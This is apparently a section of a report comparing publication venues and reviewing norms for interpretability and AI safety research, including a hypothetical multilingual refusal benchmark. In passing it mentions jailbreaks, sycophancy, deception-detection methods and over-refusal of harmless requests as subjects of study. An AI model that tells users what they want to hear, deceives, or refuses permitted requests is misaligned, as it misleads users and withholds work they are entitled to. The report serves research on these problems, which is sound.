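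Mosbach and colleagues recruited survey respondents through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, so people who cared about interpretability were probably more likely to answer. They also annotated papers from other subjects that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, which provides a useful check on the respondents' opinions. Over a third of these papers proposed new methods. For example, several new techniques for reducing bias built on datasets that interpretability researchers had made to measure stereotypes.

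The most-cited work in language research drew less on interpretability. Of the 50 most-cited papers on subjects other than interpretability, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability paper. Only 31% of survey respondents called interpretability unimportant for engineering large language models, but that was the highest share for any of the five subfields in the survey.

So interpretability papers at ACL and EMNLP reach other language researchers, and some change what those researchers build. The study cannot show whether publishing there is better than publishing elsewhere. It did not start from papers at BlackboxNLP, the machine-learning conferences or the forums, and its definition of interpretability includes work on behaviour and robustness that does not involve a model's internals.

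### BlackboxNLP and ACL since 2025

The eighth BlackboxNLP workshop, held at EMNLP in Suzhou in November 2025, received 99 submissions. According to ACL's *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025), it accepted 28 full papers, 26 extended abstracts and three papers from a shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same problem. The organisers listed mechanistic interpretability first among the workshop's topics. The programme also included safety research, such as a paper on the internal features behind jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and three abstracts on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

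The shared task used a benchmark from a machine-learning conference. Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, had published it at ICML to provide a common way of comparing mechanistic methods, and Aaron Mueller was also one of BlackboxNLP's organisers. In one half of the task, teams looked for circuits, the small sets of connected components that produce a particular behaviour. The organisers tested each circuit with activation patching. They replaced everything outside it with activations from a different input, then measured how much of the full model's preference for the correct answer remained:

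faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything replaced) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything replaced)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. The organisers averaged the distance from 1 over circuits of different sizes, so lower scores are better. On a task where GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, must choose the right name, random circuits scored 0.75, the best existing methods 0.03 and the best entries 0.02. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) attribute the teams' gains to combining several methods and removing components whose effects were inconsistent.

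An EMNLP workshop used an ICML benchmark, which is good evidence that the two groups of researchers now share methods. It is weaker evidence that they share a community, because only four teams entered the shared task, and one of them included two of the workshop's organisers, Belinkov and Dana Arad.

BlackboxNLP 2026, at EMNLP in Budapest, ran a reproducibility challenge that invited teams to test published results against stronger baselines and on other datasets and models. The organisers' short reading list included two LessWrong posts, one co-written by Nanda, alongside a paper from EMNLP 2025. It also included a paper Nanda published at BlackboxNLP in 2023, so some leading mechanistic researchers had used the ACL side's main workshop even before the preprint rule changed.

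ACL 2026's special theme, the explainability of language models, was another chance to attract mechanistic interpretability researchers. ACL invited papers on models' internal workings. One suggested topic, which mechanistic researchers also study, was finding "knobs" in a model's activations that control behaviour such as declining to answer. The theme received 124 submissions, about 1% of the conference's total, and ACL accepted 29 to the main conference and 27 to Findings. The theme's main-conference acceptance rate was 23.4%, compared with 18.9% overall, a difference of only five or six papers.

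In the call, the theme was separate from ACL's permanent area for interpretability and analysis, where authors could still send their work. The small number of submissions to the theme therefore does not mean that interpretability is a minor subject at ACL. The totals also do not show how many of the theme's authors came from the mechanistic community.

### The mechanistic workshops

The mechanistic interpretability community's workshop met at ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML again in July 2026. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended at NeurIPS. Competition for workshop places was strong in 2026, when ICML (2026) chose 44 of 247 proposals. It had received about 150 the year before.

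The workshop's rules suit people used to sharing unfinished work. The workshop is non-archival, so papers presented there do not count as formally published and can still be submitted to a conference. In 2024, the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited research papers as well as position pieces and clear explanations of existing ideas, both of which are common on the forums. Its 2026 call, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, also welcomed papers already accepted by ICML or under review at NeurIPS. BlackboxNLP has a non-archival option too, but authors who choose its archival track must withdraw the paper from other venues if BlackboxNLP accepts it.

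The two research communities have become harder to separate by their members or their definitions. Atticus Geiger, whose 2020 BlackboxNLP paper was one of the first to use patching, organised the 2024 mechanistic workshop with Nanda, Mor Geva (a co-author of the Mosbach study) and others. They described the field as reverse engineering a network's algorithms, but the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) more broadly invited any work that helps people use a network's internal states to understand it. That description is close to Saphra and Wiegreffe's broad technical meaning and would include much of the work at BlackboxNLP.

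All three mechanistic interpretability workshops have been at machine-learning conferences, while all nine editions of BlackboxNLP have been at ACL or EMNLP. Matching the workshops' author lists year by year would show whether researchers increasingly move between the two series, which can't be inferred from the overlap among a few prominent organisers.

Researchers in both communities also disagree in much the same way about what interpretability is for. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned the 2026 workshop around a debate between "pragmatic" approaches, which roughly seek tools for particular problems, and "ambitious" ones, which roughly seek a full account of how models compute. In Mosbach and colleagues' survey, some language researchers wanted findings that would help them build better models, while others valued understanding for its own sake.

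## How benchmarks, analysis and position papers are judged

Many machine learning papers introduce a method and show that it outperforms earlier ones. Much safety research instead measures how often a model gives dangerous answers, explains why it does so, or argues for what developers should do about it. A reviewer who expects a new method and a top score might reject this work, so the conferences have written rules for judging it.

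### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method for comparing models. EMNLP has no separate track for benchmarks. Authors would normally choose "Resources and Evaluation", an area in EMNLP's 2026 call for papers, and their papers go through the same ARR review as any other. ACL has also given separate awards to resource papers, whose main contribution is a resource such as a dataset or tool.

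ACL Rolling Review (ARR) reviewers score a paper's soundness, how exciting they find it, and its overall merit. ARR treats excitement as a matter of taste and tells reviewers that a paper may deserve a place in the main conference even if it doesn't excite them. One of its examples is a high-quality resource for a language that doesn't yet have one. This helps authors who extend an existing safety test to new languages, because such work can be valuable without seeming very original.

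NeurIPS has a separate track, which it renamed from "Datasets & Benchmarks" to "Evaluations & Datasets" in 2026. NeurIPS (2026) argued that researchers often disagree because they evaluate models differently, so evaluation deserves study in its own right. The track now puts more emphasis on papers that audit or criticise existing benchmarks, and it explicitly includes red-teaming. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers, and NeurIPS aims to review them just as strictly, so the track is not a second tier like Findings.

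To get into this track, authors who release a dataset must also explain what claims the data can support, under what assumptions, and with what limits. If the dataset is a set of questions about making weapons, for example, they would need to explain whether a low score means that a model lacks the knowledge or only that it declines to share it. Authors don't need to introduce a new model or beat earlier results. Any new data must be available to reviewers at submission, along with a machine-readable description that covers biases and intended uses. If the main contribution is reusable software, such as a benchmark suite, authors must submit the code too.

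A paper's main contribution determines whether it belongs in the Evaluations & Datasets track or the main track. NeurIPS (2026) gives the example of a paper that tests language models on legal tasks. The paper suits Evaluations & Datasets if its main contribution is the test and its findings, but it suits the main track if the findings lead to a better method for legal reasoning. By the same logic, a new test of jailbreaks belongs in Evaluations & Datasets and a new defence against them in the main track. Authors can't switch tracks after submitting.

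The latest ICML and ICLR calls don't mention a separate benchmark track. ICML lists evaluation among its main-track topics, and ICLR lists "datasets and benchmarks". Silva and Oduro's count leaves out the NeurIPS benchmark track, so it probably understates how much safety work NeurIPS publishes compared with ICML and ICLR.

### Analysis papers

An analysis paper reports a finding about existing models, such as which internal signals a model uses when it refuses a request. Reviewers may object that it has no new method or doesn't improve on the best published score. ACL Rolling Review lists both objections as common problems with reviews. Under its guidelines, a reviewer who thinks a method is old must cite the earlier work, and should not call a paper unoriginal just because it is an analysis or a reproduction. The guidelines also describe a top score as "neither necessary nor sufficient"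 for a scientific contribution.

The list also warns reviewers against asking for experiments that aren't needed to support the paper's claims, or for comparisons with closed models for their own sake. The second warning helps interpretability researchers, who usually can't examine a closed model's internals.

The machine-learning conferences have rules similar to EMNLP's. NeurIPS and ICML both tell reviewers that originality doesn't require a new method, and that new insights from evaluating existing methods are equally valuable. ICLR tells reviewers that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not by itself a reason to reject a paper. The written rules therefore give analysis no clear advantage at EMNLP.

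The rules differ more for negative results. ACL Rolling Review holds them to the same standard as positive ones, so authors must show why the result is interesting and important. The NeurIPS main track has a "Negative Results" category with a high bar for significance and originality. The result must contradict a popular belief, and the paper must analyze it more deeply than a report of a failed experiment would.

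Suppose a team finds that a popular method for detecting deception stops working on larger models. ARR reviewers should not mark the paper down because the result is negative. Reviewers in the NeurIPS category would also want to know whether people had expected the method to work, and to see some analysis of the failure. The team might do better in Evaluations & Datasets, which welcomes negative results from thorough tests.

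ARR also rejects any paper that lacks a limitations section, without sending it to review. Because this rule forces authors to list their own paper's faults, ARR tells reviewers not to copy the list into their reviews as reasons to reject. A reviewer who thinks a limitation invalidates the work has to explain why. ICML asks reviewers whether the paper discusses its limitations adequately, and tells them to reward authors for being open about limitations.

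ARR reviewers should also watch for claims that go beyond the evidence. The guidelines give the example of treating a few question-answering tests as proof of "reasoning". A safety paper would make the same mistake if it called a model safe because the model refused a few hundred test questions.

### Position papers

ICML introduced a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025 (Engelhardt and Rudin, 2025, *NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*). ICLR's 2027 call for papers doesn't mention one.

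ICML judges position papers mainly on whether they make a compelling case that deserves more attention, whether or not the reviewer agrees. The title must state the position, and the paper must address credible opposing arguments in a section called "Alternative Views". Reviewers also consider whether the paper sets out plausible steps and who should take them. ICML's suggested topics include licensing and monitoring AI systems after release, so a paper arguing that developers should publish their safety tests would fit well.

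In the NeurIPS position paper track, the section on opposing views is optional. For 2026, NeurIPS (2026) promised to put more emphasis on how well authors argue their position. Authors must also explain in up to 250 words why the paper belongs in the track, and NeurIPS may reject it if it clearly belongs in another. They must write most of the text themselves and may use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. Reviewers must promise not to write their reviews with AI.

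EMNLP has no position track, but ARR accepts position papers as a standard type of contribution. EMNLP's theme track excluded them in 2025 but invited them in 2026, when the theme was "New Missions for NLP Research". That theme was about what the field should work on now that strong general-purpose models are widely available. One suggested topic was how to measure progress beyond leaderboards, including by trustworthiness and robustness. A paper on how to test chatbots for safety would have suited the theme, but one calling for limits on the computing power used in training would have suited ICML or NeurIPS better.

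ICML may also review a controversial position paper more fairly. Its reviewers fill in a form designed for position papers, with instructions not to comment on whether they agree. ARR reviewers score position papers on the same three scales as experimental papers, and a reviewer who dislikes a paper's conclusion could easily give it a low score for excitement.

EMNLP is more open to surveys, and its call for papers invites them. The NeurIPS position track excludes literature reviews, so it would not have accepted the review of multilingual safety research that Yong and colleagues published at EMNLP 2025.

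### Whether reviewers follow the rules

Reviewers don't always follow the guidelines. ACL's *Reviewing Advice*, written for its 2021 conference, criticizes some earlier reviewers for giving low scores to any system that fell short of the best published results. ARR's guidelines describe a reviewer who dismissed a resource paper as mostly a description of how the authors collected their data.

In *LAZYREVIEW: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such objections in 684 ARR reviews from 2022. GPT-4 picked out suspicious passages from the reviewers' lists of weaknesses, and experienced reviewers labelled 500 of them. The most common problem was asking for extra experiments without a good reason, followed by unsupported complaints about novelty and complaints about the paper's English. The same habits made up 24.3% of the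 problems that authors at ACL 2023 reported with their reviews.

The first two complaints could easily hurt an analysis paper, but the study doesn't show how often they did. GPT-4 selected the passages because they looked bad, so the frequencies of complaints among them don't represent reviews in general. Purkayastha and colleagues also didn't compare scores for different types of paper or study reviews from the machine-learning conferences.

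The labelling was difficult. When two annotators used ARR's own guidelines, their agreement on which problem a passage had was only 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, rising to 0.52 once they had fuller guidelines with examples. An area chair might therefore struggle to decide whether a reviewer has broken a particular rule. Clearer guidance does seem to help, since people who rewrote reviews with the problems marked produced more thorough and useful reviews than those who worked without the marks.

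ARR has let authors report these problems since October 2024, so its reviews may have improved since those in the study. ARR and NeurIPS both now ask authors what type of contribution their paper makes, so they could publish average scores and acceptance rates for each type. Those figures would be better evidence of how benchmarks and analysis papers fare than the guidelines are.

### A refusal benchmark in 20 languages

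A hypothetical team builds a benchmark of how models refuse harmful requests in 20 languages. It has 200 harmful requests and 200 similar-looking harmless ones per language, 8,000 in all. The harmless requests are there to test whether models refuse too much. The team runs eight models and uses another language model to judge whether each answer is a refusal.

| Conference | Where the benchmark would go | What reviewers would probably ask |
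|---|---|---|
| EMNLP | "Resources and Evaluation" area | Are the translations and scores reliable in every language? |
| NeurIPS | Evaluations & Datasets track | What do refusal rates show about safety, and can others rerun the test? |
| ICML | Main track, under evaluation or trustworthy machine learning | What do the results teach machine learning researchers? |
| ICLR | Main track, under datasets and benchmarks | What new knowledge do the results add? |

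Reviewers at all four venues should ask about the judge, and ARR's guidelines specifically tell reviewers to check whether authors have validated a language model they use for scoring. Suppose one of the models refuses 90% of harmful requests in both English and Yoruba. If the judge detects every refusal in English but only 80% of them in Yoruba, and makes no other mistakes, the benchmark will report refusal rates of 90% and 72% (0.9 × 0.8). The 18-point gap would look like a serious safety problem but come entirely from the judge. To rule this out, the team could have fluent speakers check a sample of answers in each language.

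At EMNLP, reviewers could also ask why the team chose these languages and models, whether it has disclosed problems with the translations, and under what terms others may use the data. Separate ethics reviewers would handle questions about how the translators were treated and paid. Reviewers shouldn't criticize the team for covering only 20 languages unless the paper's claims depend on covering more.

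NeurIPS would be harder, because the team might not want to publish 4,000 harmful requests. The track allows restricted access only when it serves the public good, and the application process must be quick, open to a large section of the public and likely to last for years. NeurIPS gives reviewers a similar example of a dataset for testing child-safety safeguards that doesn't seem to have suitable access controls. A reviewer who isn't sure how to fix this should request an ethics review. The team could keep some requests private so that developers can't train on them, but the public part must be the main contribution.

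ICLR submissions are public, so the team would need to keep its most dangerous examples out of the paper from the start. Reviewers at both ICLR and ICML might find a table of refusal rates insubstantial, and the paper would be stronger if it explained why safeguards fail in some languages.

If EMNLP accepted the benchmark only to Findings, it would probably be because the chairs thought it sound but wanted more novelty or impact for the main conference. The team would then have to choose between publishing in Findings and trying elsewhere, because ICML, for example, doesn't accept papers that are substantially similar to published ones. The three machine-learning conferences have no equivalent of Findings, so a paper they narrowly reject remains unpublished.

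The team could also consider COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling, which began in 2024. It covers only language models, so its reviewers are likely to know the subject, whereas a general machine learning conference might assign the paper to someone who works mostly on images or robots.

### Citations

Researchers who want citations have some reason to prefer ICLR. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, collected citation counts for 60,406 long papers from the main tracks of seven conferences between 2014 and 2024. ICLR papers averaged 230 citations, compared with 127 at NeurIPS and 81 at EMNLP. The study did not include ICML or Findings papers.

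A few famous papers can raise an average a lot. NAACL's average of 163 citations was higher than NeurIPS's, probably in part because NAACL published the extremely widely cited paper on the BERT language model in 2019. The gap between ICLR and EMNLP was much smaller in medians than in averages, with a median of 35 citations for ICLR papers and 20 for EMNLP papers.

When Ma and colleagues used a one-year window for citations, which reduces the advantage of older papers, ICLR still ranked first, but ACL ranked above NeurIPS, and EMNLP ranked below all three. The gap therefore isn't simply between machine-learning conferences and ACL-family venues.

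None of this shows that a paper would get more citations by moving from EMNLP to ICLR. Authors may send their strongest work to ICLR, and the two venues' papers cover subjects with research communities of different sizes. Citations are also a poor measure of a paper's value for safety. If a developer used the refusal benchmark to fix a model's weakness in Yoruba before release, the benchmark could protect many people without being cited.
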